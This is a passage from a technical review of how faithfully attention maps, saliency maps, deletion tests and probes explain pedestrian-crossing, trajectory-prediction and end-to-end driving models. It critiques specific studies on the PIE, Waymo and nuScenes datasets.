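Here $N$ is the number of neighbours and $T_p$ is the number of past steps. With confidence of at least $1-\eta$, a new random shift then has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of producing a gap larger than $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues set both $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ to 0.01. With these values, the formula requires about 20,300 samples for eight past steps and five neighbours.

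The guarantee applies to the fitted error, not the ranking. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 metres and one coordinate has a coefficient of 1. Moving that coordinate by 3 centimetres changes the fitted error by only 3 centimetres, so a predictor that ignored the coordinate could still satisfy the guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the fit by moving every coordinate 3 centimetres in whichever direction should raise the error. The errors were close to those from a standard gradient-based attack, with an average difference of 0.06 metres for Trajectron++ and 0.18 metres for AgentFormer, another path predictor. This is evidence that the signs of the coefficients are faithful, but not their sizes, because every coordinate moves the full 3 centimetres however large its coefficient is.

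In one scene tested with four predictors, the target's own path and its latest steps tended to matter most. Even a rule that just repeats the last observed step would show this pattern. Under that rule, shifting the last two observed positions 3 centimetres in opposite directions moves the predicted position 12 steps later by 75 centimetres. The predictors differed more in which neighbours influenced them. The most influential neighbours were walking towards the target for MemoNet and away from it for Trajectron++. This difference comes from a single scene, so it may not hold generally, and shifts of 3 centimetres don't test what would happen if a neighbour stopped or disappeared.

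Zhang and colleagues also fit the distance from the predictor's original output, which doesn't require the true future. A linear function is a poor choice here because the distance grows whichever way a coordinate moves. If equal shifts to the left and right change the path by the same amount, the graph is V-shaped and the best straight line through it is flat, so the coefficient is 0 however strongly the predictor reacts. Fitting the predicted position itself would solve this problem.

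### Shuffling one input at a time

For crossing predictors, researchers can measure feature importance by shuffling one input's values among the test clips, leaving the correct answers and the other inputs in place. The permutation importance of input $i$ is the average drop in performance:

$$\text{PI}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(M - M_i^{(j)}\right)$$

$M$ is the predictor's score on the intact clips, such as its accuracy, and $M_i^{(j)}$ is its score after the $j$-th of $N$ shuffles.

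Unlike replacing an input with zeros, shuffling uses only values that occur in the data, but it can produce impossible combinations. For example, a clip in which a pedestrian quickly gets larger in the image as the car approaches might receive the speed of a stationary car. The predictor's error on that clip may reflect this contradiction more than how it normally uses speed.

Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, reduced this problem by shuffling only among clips with a similar context. They divided the validation and test clips of PIE, a dataset of six hours of driving in Toronto, into 16 overlapping sets. The sets differ in road type, traffic light, distance to the pedestrian, whether there was a crosswalk, and whether the car was stopped, accelerating, slowing down or driving steadily.

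They tested five predictors with distinct architectures, including recurrent networks, a transformer and a graph network. All five received the same four inputs, covering half a second. The table gives each input's average importance across predictors and contexts. AUC is the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who crosses than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

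| Shuffled input | Drop in accuracy | Drop in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding box (the pedestrian's position and size in the image) | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Car's speed | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Image of the pedestrian and surroundings | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Body pose | 1.3% | 1.4% |

Bounding boxes ranked first for every predictor, so this result doesn't depend on one design. The low score for pose is more surprising, since several earlier studies found pose very useful. Azarmi and colleagues point out that pose estimates are often wrong for distant or partly hidden people. Duplicated information could also explain the low score, because the image still shows the person's body after a researcher shuffles the pose data.

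Shuffling within a context can't measure the effect of anything that all the clips in that context share. When the car is stopped, for example, every speed is zero, so shuffling changes nothing and speed gets an importance of 0. Yet the model may predict a crossing because the car is stopped. The 5.1% for speed therefore probably understates how much the predictors rely on it.

### Predicting the driver instead of the pedestrian

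Most people who cross in PIE do so when the car is stationary or slow. Azarmi and colleagues trained a model on the car's speed alone, and it reached an AUC of 0.83. Three of the five full predictors have lower published scores (0.75, 0.79 and 0.80), although the test conditions may not have been identical. The car had a human driver, and drivers slow down when they think someone is about to step out. The speed therefore reflects the driver's prediction, which a network can copy without learning much about pedestrians.

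To test for this bias, Azarmi and colleagues took clips of people crossing in front of a slowing car and substituted speeds from cars driving steadily, which lowered AUC by 12.8%. Substituting speeds from slowing cars into clips of people who didn't cross in front of a steadily moving car lowered it by 7.8%. The paper doesn't make clear which clips they used. The text describes clips that meet both conditions, but the notation means clips that meet either, and AUC can't be calculated from crossing pedestrians alone.

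The predictors also did badly when the car's speed was misleading. In 17 clips, someone crossed while the car was accelerating, and the five predictors each recognised between two and seven of these crossings. In 28 clips, someone crossed while the car had a green light, and each predictor recognised between six and 13. The samples are small, and these crossings may be hard to predict for other reasons, but one would expect these failures from predictors that rely on the car slowing down as a cue.

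In a self-driving car, the predictor could give a low probability of crossing because the car isn't slowing down, and the planner would then have no reason to slow down. Open-loop tests on recordings can't reveal this problem, because the human drivers in them braked wherever braking was needed.

Azarmi and colleagues tried replacing the car's speed with the rate at which the distance to the pedestrian changes. The first exchange then lowered AUC by 6.9% instead of 12.8%, but the predictors were no more accurate overall. The new input also still depends on the car's speed, because the distance to a pedestrian standing directly ahead shrinks at that speed.

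### What a heat map over the body leaves out

A developer who applies Grad-CAM to one of these predictors gets a heat map of the image input only. The map leaves out the car's speed, which the predictor receives as a separate number. Suppose the predictor's score for crossing is 3.2, of which 3 comes from the speed and 0.2 from the image. The heat map shows how the 0.2 is distributed over the image. Plotting software often scales the colours to the highest value in the map, so the pedestrian's legs can be bright red even though they had almost no effect on the score.

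Such a map may still be faithful to the part of the network that processes the image. It can help a developer check whether that part responds to the pedestrian or to a parked car in the background. But it can't show that the predictor expected a crossing because of how the person was moving. To test that, the developer could keep the image and substitute speeds from other clips. If the probability of crossing changes far more than when the image is replaced, the bright patch on the legs explains very little of the prediction. The same applies to the bounding box, a list of coordinates that had the largest effect in Azarmi and colleagues' tests.

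### Attention over groups of inputs

Some recent crossing predictors assign attention weights to whole groups of inputs, so a chart of the weights can include the car's speed. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) uses four groups: the pedestrian's behaviour, the bounding box, the vehicle's motion and the surroundings. It interprets each group's weight as that group's importance.

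On PIE, one attention head puts 47% of its weight on behaviour and another puts 49% on vehicle motion, but leaving out vehicle motion lowers accuracy more (from 0.90 to 0.83) than leaving out behaviour (from 0.90 to 0.88). On one version of JAAD, another crossing dataset, three of the four heads put the most weight on the surroundings (39% to 57%). But accuracy falls by about the same amount without the surroundings (0.05) as without behaviour (0.06) or vehicle motion (0.04).

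The paper also replaces the last attention step with a plain average, much like Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights. Accuracy falls by 0.01 to 0.04, but AUC rises on all three test sets, including from 0.89 to 0.94 on PIE. The predictor evidently works about as well without the final attention weights, although the test kept its earlier attention layers.

*Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with separate inputs for the pedestrian's attention (such as gaze), the pedestrian's position, the traffic situation, and interactions between these. In the paper's examples, the model typically gives each input a weight of about 0.25. Leaving out the traffic situation lowers F1 from 0.90 to 0.75, but leaving out the interactions doesn't lower it. Yet Ashayer and colleagues interpret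 a weight of about 0.26 on interactions in one ambiguous scene as a sign that the model relies on the interactions.

The weights come from PSI 2.0 and the deletion results from PSI 1.0, a smaller version of the same dataset, so comparing them doesn't directly test faithfulness. Still, one couldn't infer such unequal effects from nearly equal weights. The traffic input also includes encoded text, and the dataset's text comes from people explaining why they thought the pedestrian would or wouldn't cross. As with speed in PIE, part of the predictor's accuracy may come from human predictions already in its input.

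### Predicting through learned concepts

Feng, Carballo and colleagues (2024), in *MulCPred*, tried to build the explanation into the predictor. Their network takes five types of input: the pedestrian's appearance, skeleton and trajectory, the surroundings, and the car's acceleration. It learns ten concepts for each type. A concept is a pattern such as the presence of a crosswalk, and its activation $s_i$ measures how strongly that pattern appears in a clip. The score for action $c$ is a weighted sum,

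$$z_c = \sum_i s_i w_{ic},$$

so each concept's contribution is exactly $s_i w_{ic}$. To show what a concept means, Feng and colleagues display the three training clips that activate it most, with heat maps for the inputs that have an image.

They tested the weights with a deletion curve that allows for negative values. First they zeroed every concept with a negative weight for an action, which should maximize that action's probability. Then they removed the remaining concepts in order, starting with the largest weight, and finally restored the negative ones.

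The area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.52 for crossing on PIE. On TITAN, a dataset of driving in Tokyo, it was 0.45 for crossing and 0.37 for basic actions such as walking and sitting. Feng and colleagues also ranked the inputs of PCPA, one of the five predictors in Azarmi and colleagues' study, by attention weight, and the corresponding areas were larger, at 0.65, 0.62 and 0.63. The concept weights did better, but the two rankings come from different networks. PCPA has only four types of input to remove, and attention weights are never negative. A random ranking of each network's inputs would have made the results easier to interpret.

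Ranking concepts by weight also has the same problem as attention maps, because a concept with a large weight contributes nothing if its activation is zero. Feng and colleagues conclude that visual inputs matter more than the trajectory and the car's motion because the visual weights are generally larger, but that doesn't follow unless the activations are of similar size. The conclusion also conflicts with Azarmi and colleagues' results for PIE, where the bounding box and speed mattered more than the image, although the predictors and some of the inputs differed.

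The deletion test covers only the last step of the network, from concepts to actions, so it doesn't test whether a concept means what its three example clips suggest. Some concepts have no obvious meaning, and one seems to respond to the upper edge of the image. In a version trained without a penalty for similar concepts, all ten appearance concepts seemed to respond to the black padding around the cropped images. That version predicted crossings at least as accurately as the one trained with the penalty on both datasets.

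Feng and colleagues also removed the concepts they couldn't recognise and tested the network on the dataset it hadn't been trained on. For the network trained on PIE, accuracy on TITAN rose from 0.35 to 0.57, which they interpret as better generalisation. But AUC fell from 0.56 to 0.50, so the edited network was no better than chance at telling who was more likely to cross. Removing the concepts may simply have shifted its predictions towards the more common outcome.

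## Comparison with human judgements of which agents matter

People watching a recording of traffic can usually identify the road users that a driver has to respond to. Their judgements are useful for comparing attention and saliency maps because they don't depend on any particular network and allow every method to be scored on the same scale. A map that agrees with these judgements is plausible, but it is faithful only if the network relied on the same agents, and people make the judgements without knowing anything about the network. When researchers deleted the agents that people consider irrelevant, leading trajectory predictors often changed their predictions.

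### Labelling the Waymo recordings

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people label the validation scenes of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The labellers watched 20-second recordings and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence how a human drove the ego vehicle. Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as causal if any of them marked it and non-causal otherwise.

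On average, 13% of the agents in a scene were marked as causal by at least one of the five labellers. All five agreed on most of these, but 24% had only one vote, so requiring two would have lowered the share to about 10%. Causal agents were 28 metres from the ego vehicle on average, compared with 49 metres for all agents. Cyclists were the most likely to be marked as causal and pedestrians the least.

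Roelofs and colleagues wanted to delete irrelevant agents without changing the correct path, so they counted an agent as causal if even one of the five people had marked it. This rule is less suitable for scoring maps, because a map loses as much for omitting an agent with one vote as for omitting one with five. The labels also cover 20 seconds, while each test example for a predictor lasts 9.1 seconds, so an agent that matters only at the end of the recording counts as causal in earlier examples too.

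### Small changes on average, large changes in single scenes

Roelofs and colleagues deleted all the non-causal agents and reran three predictors: MultiPath++, which is built around LSTMs, and Scene Transformer and Wayformer, which are built around attention. Each predicted six possible paths for the ego vehicle. If $e_i$ is the minADE in scene $i$ and $e'_i$ is the minADE after the deletion, the mean per-scene change is

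$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert e'_i - e_i \rvert$$

The table gives the results in metres, averaged over predictions of three, five and eight seconds.

| Predictor | Average error, all agents | Average error, non-causal agents deleted | Mean per-scene change | Change as a share of original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 37.5% |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 26.8% |
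| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 25.7% |

Three further versions, trained to predict every agent instead of only the ego vehicle, had shares between 25% and 35%.

Deleting the agents that people call irrelevant raised the average error of MultiPath++ by only 0.019 metres, but it changed the error in each scene by 0.141 metres on average. The figures differ because the deletion improved the prediction in 43% of scenes. Scenes that got worse added 0.080 metres to the average error, and scenes that got better subtracted 0.061. The small rise in average error therefore understates how much MultiPath++ uses these agents. The near-zero effects of neighbours that Makansi and colleagues found in older predictors are also averages in which increases and decreases can cancel.

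Even the per-scene change in error, 0.141 metres, is only a lower bound on how far the predicted paths moved, because the error in any scene can't change by more than the paths did.

The percentages are the mean change divided by the mean error, so they don't mean that a typical prediction changed by a quarter or a third. In most scenes the error changed by no more than 10 centimetres, but in a few it changed by over a metre, and sometimes by as much as eight metres. These few scenes may not matter to a developer comparing predictors, but an investigator may be examining one of them.

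### When a faithful map looks wrong

An attention map that highlights a parked car may be accurate, because the predictor may be using that car. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted all the stationary agents, the error changed by an average of 0.089 metres per scene. Some stationary agents do matter to a driver, such as a car stopped in the lane ahead, but many are parked at the roadside. When the non-causal agents were removed from one scene, MultiPath++ predicted some paths that turned right in the middle of a straight road.

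Roelofs and colleagues suggest that predictors partly infer the drivable area from the surrounding agents, even though the input includes a detailed road map. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues suggest something similar about pedestrians on the sidewalk. If they are right, a row of parked cars helps the predictor locate the edge of the road, and a faithful attention or saliency map has to highlight those cars. A developer who dismissed that attention or saliency map as faulty would miss a weakness in the predictor.

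In another scene, Scene Transformer failed to predict that the ego vehicle would drive straight on, possibly because of an agent ahead that no labeller had marked as causal. Without that agent and the other non-causal agents, it predicted the correct path. A faithful map of the failed prediction would have highlighted the agent ahead, but a comparison with the labels would have counted this as an error.

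Human labels can show which maps are more faithful only if the predictor relies on the agents that people marked, and it isn't clear that Scene Transformer does. Deleting all the agents labelled causal changed its error by 0.068 metres per scene, and deleting all the non-causal agents changed it by 0.067.

Researchers use agreement with labels as evidence that attention explains a network. *HUMOF* (2025) predicts how people move in scenes with objects and other people. In 83.85% of cases, the three scene elements it attended to most included the object the person was interacting with, compared with 10.56% by chance. This result doesn't test whether the predicted movement depends on that object.

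### Emptied streets

Deleting all the non-causal agents removes about 87% of the road users in an average scene. Few training scenes may be that empty, so the predictors may have reacted to the unusual scene rather than to the loss of any particular car. Roelofs and colleagues raise this possibility. They also ran a milder test, in which they deleted a random selection of non-causal agents equal in number to the causal ones. The table gives the mean per-scene change in metres.

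| Predictor | All causal agents deleted | All non-causal agents deleted | Equal number of non-causal agents deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.153 | 0.141 | 0.062 |
| Scene Transformer | 0.068 | 0.067 | 0.023 |
| Wayformer | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.042 |
| Average of all six versions | 0.145 | 0.131 | 0.051 |

Deleting causal agents has almost three times the effect of deleting the same number of non-causal ones, so human judgements contain information about which agents the predictors use. But causal agents are much closer to the ego vehicle, and the labels may do no better than a ranking by distance. Deleting non-causal agents at the same distances as the causal ones would settle this.

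The larger effect of deleting every non-causal agent could mean that the predictors break down in emptied scenes, but many small reactions could also add up to it, which is a simpler explanation. With 13% of agents causal, there are about 6.7 times as many non-causal agents as causal ones, so deleting them all takes 6.7 times as many deletions as removing a number equal to the causal agents. If each deletion shifted the prediction slightly in a random direction, the total effect would grow with the square root of the number of deletions, or by a factor of 2.6. The measured effect also grew by a factor of 2.6, from 0.051 to 0.131 metres. This calculation is rough because the number of agents varies between scenes.

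Training on scenes with missing agents should reduce the problem if unfamiliar scenes are the cause. Roelofs and colleagues retrained the version of MultiPath++ that predicts every agent, dropping stationary agents from the training scenes with probability 0.1. The mean per-scene change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, and the average error fell from 0.900 to 0.819. In a separate experiment, they used the labels to drop non-causal agents, and the change fell only from 0.150 to 0.138 metres.

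Most of the sensitivity remained in both experiments. However, training with one agent in ten removed does little to prepare a model for scenes with almost nine in ten removed, so the unfamiliarity of those scenes could still explain the sensitivity.

Overfitting probably also contributes. A predictor might memorise, for example, that a certain number of cars in a distant car park coincided with a certain path. When Roelofs and colleagues trained the same version of MultiPath++ on a tenth of the data, the per-scene change was 37% of the original error, compared with 25% when they used all of it.

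### Problems with the labels

*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the labels and found two problems. First, the labels leave out indirect effects. If the ego vehicle is behind a queue of five cars, Roelofs and colleagues expected labellers to mark only the car directly in front of it. Yet if the car at the head of the queue brakes, the ego vehicle will soon have to brake too. A good predictor could use this early warning. Deleting the head car would then make its prediction worse, and the test would count that as a flaw.

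The other problem is that people judge agents one at a time, whereas the test deletes them together. Under the labelling instructions, an agent is non-causal if the driver would do the same without it. If there are two pedestrians and either one is enough to stop the car, this definition, taken literally, makes both non-causal, although removing both would clear the road. Labellers probably marked both as causal anyway, since they were told to include doubtful cases, but they may have missed less obvious combinations.

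Rahimi and colleagues measured true effects using ORCA, a simulator in which pedestrians follow fixed rules for avoiding one another. They could delete a pedestrian, rerun the scene and see how far the target's real path moved. When they removed more than two non-causal neighbours at once, the target often changed its path, so a predictor would be right to change its prediction in those scenes.

They then deleted neighbours one at a time and compared each predictor's reaction with the true effect:

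$$\text{causal error} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lvert \hat{\mathcal{E}}_i - \mathcal{E}_i\rvert$$

Here $K$ is the number of neighbours, $\mathcal{E}_i$ is how far the real path moves without neighbour $i$, and $\hat{\mathcal{E}}_i$ is how far the predicted path moves. Across six predictors, the error was between 0.024 and 0.049 for non-causal neighbours, between 0.330 and 0.723 for neighbours with a direct effect, and slightly higher for those with an indirect effect. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that predictors are already fairly robust to irrelevant neighbours, and that their main weakness is underestimating relevant ones.

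The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. A neighbour counted as non-causal only if its true effect was below 0.02, so a predictor that ignored everyone would have an error below 0.02 on these neighbours. All six predictors had errors above 0.02, so they reacted slightly to people who didn't matter. Such reactions could add up when dozens of agents are removed from a Waymo scene. The simulated scenes are also very different from Waymo's, with an average of 13 agents, of whom only 1.3 were non-causal. They can't show how much of the sensitivity that Roelofs and colleagues measured was justified.

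A map and the labels can also agree because both omit an agent that affects the target indirectly. Suppose an elderly pedestrian makes another pedestrian step into the target's path. If the predictor ignores the elderly pedestrian, a faithful map will not highlight them. A labeller who considers only direct effects will not mark them either, so the agreement hides the predictor's mistake.

Jost and colleagues object that the labels are subjective and that labelling a large dataset this way takes too much work. The labels are still useful for choosing which agents to test. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) used them to check a network that simulates traffic. When the ego vehicle repeated its recorded path instead of being controlled by the network, the other agents' realism score changed by an average of 0.025 for those the standard benchmark evaluates and 0.042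 for those labelled causal. Like PlanT's expert-based driving score, this use of the labels depends on which agents matter for driving, not on which ones a network used.

### Training attention to look right

Another response to implausible maps is to train the network to produce better ones. Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, did this with CIL++, which controls steering and acceleration using three cameras. CIL++ can drive well, but its attention maps are hard to interpret. Porres and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to make masks of everything nearby that a driver should watch, including vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders. They then added a penalty to the training:

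$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}} = \sum_j M_j \log\frac{M_j}{\bar{\alpha}_j}$$

Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, $M_j$ is the share of the mask in image patch $j$, and $\bar{\alpha}_j$ is the average attention on that patch in the last layer. The penalty is zero when the two are equal in every patch. The network needs the masks only during training.

Guiding attention made the car drive much better, especially when there was little training data. With 14 hours of driving data, the share of routes it completed in closed loop rose from 41% to 79%. With 55 hours and a harder test, the share rose only from 70% to 73%, but the driving score, which also counts infractions, rose from 36 to 58. These gains are a good reason to guide attention, whether or not the maps explain anything.

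Porres and colleagues judged the maps by eye and didn't test their faithfulness. In one scene, both the original and the guided network braked for a pedestrian, but only the guided network's map was easy to read. However, the mask depends only on the scene, so it marks the same cars and lane markings whether the network brakes, accelerates or turns. If the penalty fell to zero, the map would copy the mask and contain no information about why the network braked.

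The network can also use image patches that its map leaves dark. The penalty applies only to the last of four attention layers, so information from those patches can still reach the output through the earlier layers or any residual connections. The penalty may improve driving simply because it makes the network learn to recognise pedestrians and lane markings, which is useful whichever route the information takes.

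Porres and colleagues also tried multiplying the camera images by masks, which blacks out everything outside the masks. The network given these masked images completed 66% of routes, compared with 79% for the guided network. The guided network may have benefited from seeing parts of the scene outside the masks. But the masked-image network needed predicted masks while driving, and errors in those masks could also explain the gap.

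*TPK* guides attention with rules instead of masks. It builds on a trajectory predictor called HPTR and scores each neighbour in two ways. One score is higher the further the neighbour is inside an egg-shaped zone around the target, stretched in the direction of travel. The other depends on how far the target will have moved into the neighbour's own zone one second later. A car approaching quickly from behind therefore scores high, and a parked car that the target has already passed scores low. After combining and normalising these scores into $\beta_j$, the network mixes them with its learned attention $\alpha_j$:

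$$\alpha'_j = \sigma_j\,\alpha_j + (1-\sigma_j)\,\beta_j$$

The network learns each $\sigma_j$, which lies between 0 and 1, and a penalty keeps the result close to the rules. The network normalises the $\alpha'_j$ to sum to one and uses them to combine information about the neighbours, so the rules affect the prediction as well as the attention map.

The average minADE stayed at 0.82 metres, but that figure gives equal weight to vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The error rose from 0.96 to 1.00 metres for vehicles, which are 92% of the targets, and from 0.44 to 0.47 metres for pedestrians. It fell from 1.07 to 1.00 metres for cyclists. The final version, which also forces paths to obey physical limits, had an average error of 0.90 metres. *TPK* attributes this increase almost entirely to those limits.

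*TPK* uses an attention map to diagnose faulty reasoning in HPTR. In one scene, HPTR gives a high weight to an agent far behind the target and a low weight to the agent in front. *TPK* treats these weights as the agents' influence on the prediction, without deleting either agent to check. With the rules added, the map emphasises the agent in front. But the rules constrain only the encoder's last agent-to-agent attention layer, so the agent behind could still influence the prediction through earlier layers.

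The paper's main evidence for better interpretability is a correlation between prediction error and the gap between attention and rules. This correlation was weak in the final version, at 0.12, and no higher than without the rules. A strong correlation could help warn that a prediction may be wrong, but it wouldn't show which agent caused the mistake. Because this kind of training directly rewards a match between the attention map and human expectations, the match is also no longer evidence that the network reasons well.

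In *Curb Your Attention*, Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024) tested whether their predictor's behaviour changed. Their network estimates which agents affect which and multiplies its attention weights by these estimates. A penalty limits it to a few links between agents. The network is not trained on the human labels, so comparing its links with them is a fair test of agreement. In this comparison, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.373, where a perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.13.

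The table shows what happened when they deleted the non-causal agents. MTR is the predictor on which they built theirs.

| Predictor | minADE, all agents | Mean per-scene change as a share of original error |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 | 21.5% |
| Ahmadi and colleagues, 20% of links kept | 0.362 | 16.0% |
| Ahmadi and colleagues, 4% of links kept | 0.389 | 9.9% |

The new predictor reacts less to agents that people consider irrelevant, but its error is larger. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that a predictor that ignored all neighbours would pass this test perfectly. They report results only for deleting non-causal agents. Deleting the causal agents as well would show whether the predictor still responds to the agents that matter.

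### Whether the maps help people

Even a faithful map is of little use if people can't learn anything from it. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether people learn from maps, using 180 students and a network that identifies birds in photographs. They call the maps attention-based, but all five kinds are saliency maps, including Grad-CAM and LRP. Three groups of students received other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the network's answers.

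After a familiarisation phase, the students predicted which images the network would get right and which it would get wrong. Akula and Zhu call correct predictions of the network's successes justified positive trust and correct predictions of its failures justified negative trust, and they measure reliance by the sum of the two. This is better than asking people how much they trust a network, because a convincing but unfaithful map could raise their trust in a bad network.

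Students who saw saliency maps did not do significantly better than the control group, and they rated the maps' usefulness at 1.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. In another test, students judged which of three networks was more reliable, and the maps again gave them no advantage over the control group.

These results don't justify the paper's title. Each group had about 20 students, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. None of the maps showed a network's own attention weights. Akula and Zhu assumed, based on earlier studies, that such maps are faithful in image classification. If the maps weren't faithful, that alone could explain why they didn't help. A traffic engineer looking at a familiar kind of scene might also learn more from a map than a student looking at birds.

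Two other kinds of explanation did significantly better than the maps. One showed students how much a concept such as stripes mattered to the network's output. The other, a counterfactual explanation, showed what change to the photograph would change the output. A similar explanation for a trajectory predictor would show how the predicted path changes when the cyclist is removed, which is what a deletion test measures.

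## Removing objects from camera images and editing internal features

Researchers can also measure influence without starting from a heat map. They can erase an object from a camera image and compare the predicted paths, or change values inside the network and see how the prediction changes. Realistic image edits avoid the black patches of earlier tests but introduce other errors. Internal edits can show how a network represents motion, but a feature that changes the path when amplified may not contribute to an ordinary prediction.

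### Erasing one object at a time

*What Do They See?* applies Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis to Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA model that takes in camera images and plans the ego vehicle's path. The researchers picked 210 nuScenes scenes and used the front-camera frame from each scene that had the most objects. One network found the objects and another traced their outlines. An image generator then erased one object at a time and filled the gap with plausible background (inpainting), which produced 3,062 edited images.

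Alpamayo 1 samples several possible paths for each image. The effect of an object is the average distance between the mean path before and after its removal:

$$\text{AD} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \bar{p}_t^{\,\text{edited}} - \bar{p}_t^{\,\text{original}}\rVert$$

Here $\bar{p}_t$ is the mean position at step $t$ over all the sampled paths. Unlike minADE, AD can be computed without the true path. But the mean can hide changes in individual paths. Suppose half of the sampled paths pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and all of them go straight once the obstacle is removed. The mean path is straight in both cases, so AD is 0 even though every path changed.

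| Object | Number removed | Average shift in metres | Share that ranked first in their scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 19.1% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 7.7% |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 7.9% |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 3.6% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 5.0% |

Removing a car had the largest effect in 78 of the 210 scenes, more than for any other class, but only because cars are so common. With about 15 objects per scene, an object picked at random would rank first 7% of the time. An individual car ranked first less often than that, and an individual bus or truck more than twice as often. Removing a traffic light shifted the path more than removing a car did, though lights are small in the image. Among the 119 lights whose colour the researchers could determine, removing a red one shifted the path by 0.758 metres on average and removing a green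 one by 0.229 metres.

Some rankings are hard to defend as good driving. In one scene, removing a tennis racket had the largest effect, and in another, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping in front of the car. Removing an object brought the closest predicted path nearer to the true one in 49.3% of cases, about the rate expected by chance.

Repeating the analysis with other random seeds changed the rankings a lot, and only 39.7% of the top three objects stayed in the top three. If that means they stayed there in all three runs, random rankings would give about 4%, so the measure does detect some real signal. *What Do They See?* concludes that the model rarely relies on a single object. Noise from the path sampling could also reorder objects whose effects are similar, and averaging over more sampled paths would show how much of the instability it causes.

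### Errors that inpainting can introduce

Inpainting avoids the black patches that Kim and Canny used, but an image generator may change pixels outside the area the researcher chose, which a black patch does not. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which an image editor, asked to add a stop sign, put it in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars.

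An erased object can also leave traces. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had five people rate three removal tools on a five-point scale. For removing shadows, reflections and glare, two tools averaged 3.21 and 3.44, while the third averaged 4.67. Manalu and colleagues used the third and still had to discard some edits, such as those where the red glow of the taillights remained after the car was removed. If a network braked because of that glow, the car would seem to have no effect on its braking. *What Do They See?* used a different tool and reports no ratings of its edits.

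Even a flawless edit involves a guess, because the generator has to fill in whatever the object was hiding, and large vehicles hide the most. The model may plan to speed up if a bus is replaced with empty road, but may not if it is replaced with a queue of cars. Both images look realistic, but they give different estimates of the bus's effect. The generated background is therefore a baseline input, just like black pixels or an average colour.

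Removing a larger object also means repainting more of the image. The top-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average and those ranked below fifth covered fewer than 5,000, so some of the effect of removing buses and trucks may come from the amount of repainting. *What Do They See?* doesn't report the obvious control of repainting an equally large patch that contains no object.

The researchers also blanked every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image, although it normally receives several views over time. The whole input is therefore off-distribution, even if the edited street looks ordinary. Manalu and colleagues avoided this by erasing each object from every frame and camera view in which it appeared.

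### The missing comparison with attention

*What Do They See?* describes extracting the attention weights on each erased object but doesn't compare them with the resulting shifts in the path. That comparison would cover 3,062 removals, making it one of the largest tests of attention on a driving model.

The paper traces how each edit changes the numbers inside the model. In Alpamayo 1, a language model processes the images and a separate generator produces the path. In 16.9% of cases, the edit caused a below-median change in the last vector before the generator but an above-median change in prediction error. The paper concludes that the edit's influence bypassed that vector in these cases. If so, an attention map drawn for that vector would miss that influence.

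The evidence for a bypass is weak. Splitting two unrelated measures at their medians would put 25% of cases in that group, so 16.9% is less than expected by chance. The path generator also magnified differences, typically by a factor of 47 to 106 depending on the type of object, so a small change in the vector may have been enough to change the path.

### Written reasons

Some driving models also write a reason for each path. In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) checked the reasons from Alpamayo-R1 in 300 runs on 100 driving clips by matching keywords against the labelled objects and the predicted path. The reasons scored 35.3% for naming the right objects and 49.6% for stating the action in the predicted path. In 37.9% of cases where the text described a stop, the path continued. The object scoring is probably too strict, because it requires the text to mention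 any pedestrian within 30 metres along the road and 15 metres to the side, including people who don't affect the car. When Mayumu and colleagues blurred and partly covered the front image, the path changed but the text stayed the same in 14.3% of runs. But for 88 of the 100 clips, the text also varied between runs with unaltered images, so a change in wording after the blur is weak evidence that the blur caused it.

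Manalu and colleagues tested the text's influence more directly by editing it before the model generated the path. Rewriting Alpamayo-R1's stated decision moved the path by 0.48 metres more than a harmless paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.24 metres. The text therefore influences this model's path, but far less than the images do.

### Directions inside a predictor

At each layer, a transformer represents an input as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as speed, using only weighted sums of those numbers. If its predictions are accurate, the hidden state contains the property in a form that later layers could easily use.

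Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, trained probes on three trajectory predictors, Wayformer, HPTR and RedMotion, to classify agents by speed, acceleration, direction and type. On Waymo's data, the speed probe for RedMotion was right 94.5% of the time, whereas always answering "low speed" would be right about 62% of the time. This isn't very surprising, since the predictor receives past speeds as input. A probe can also read information that the rest of the network ignores, so its accuracy doesn't show that the predictor uses that information.

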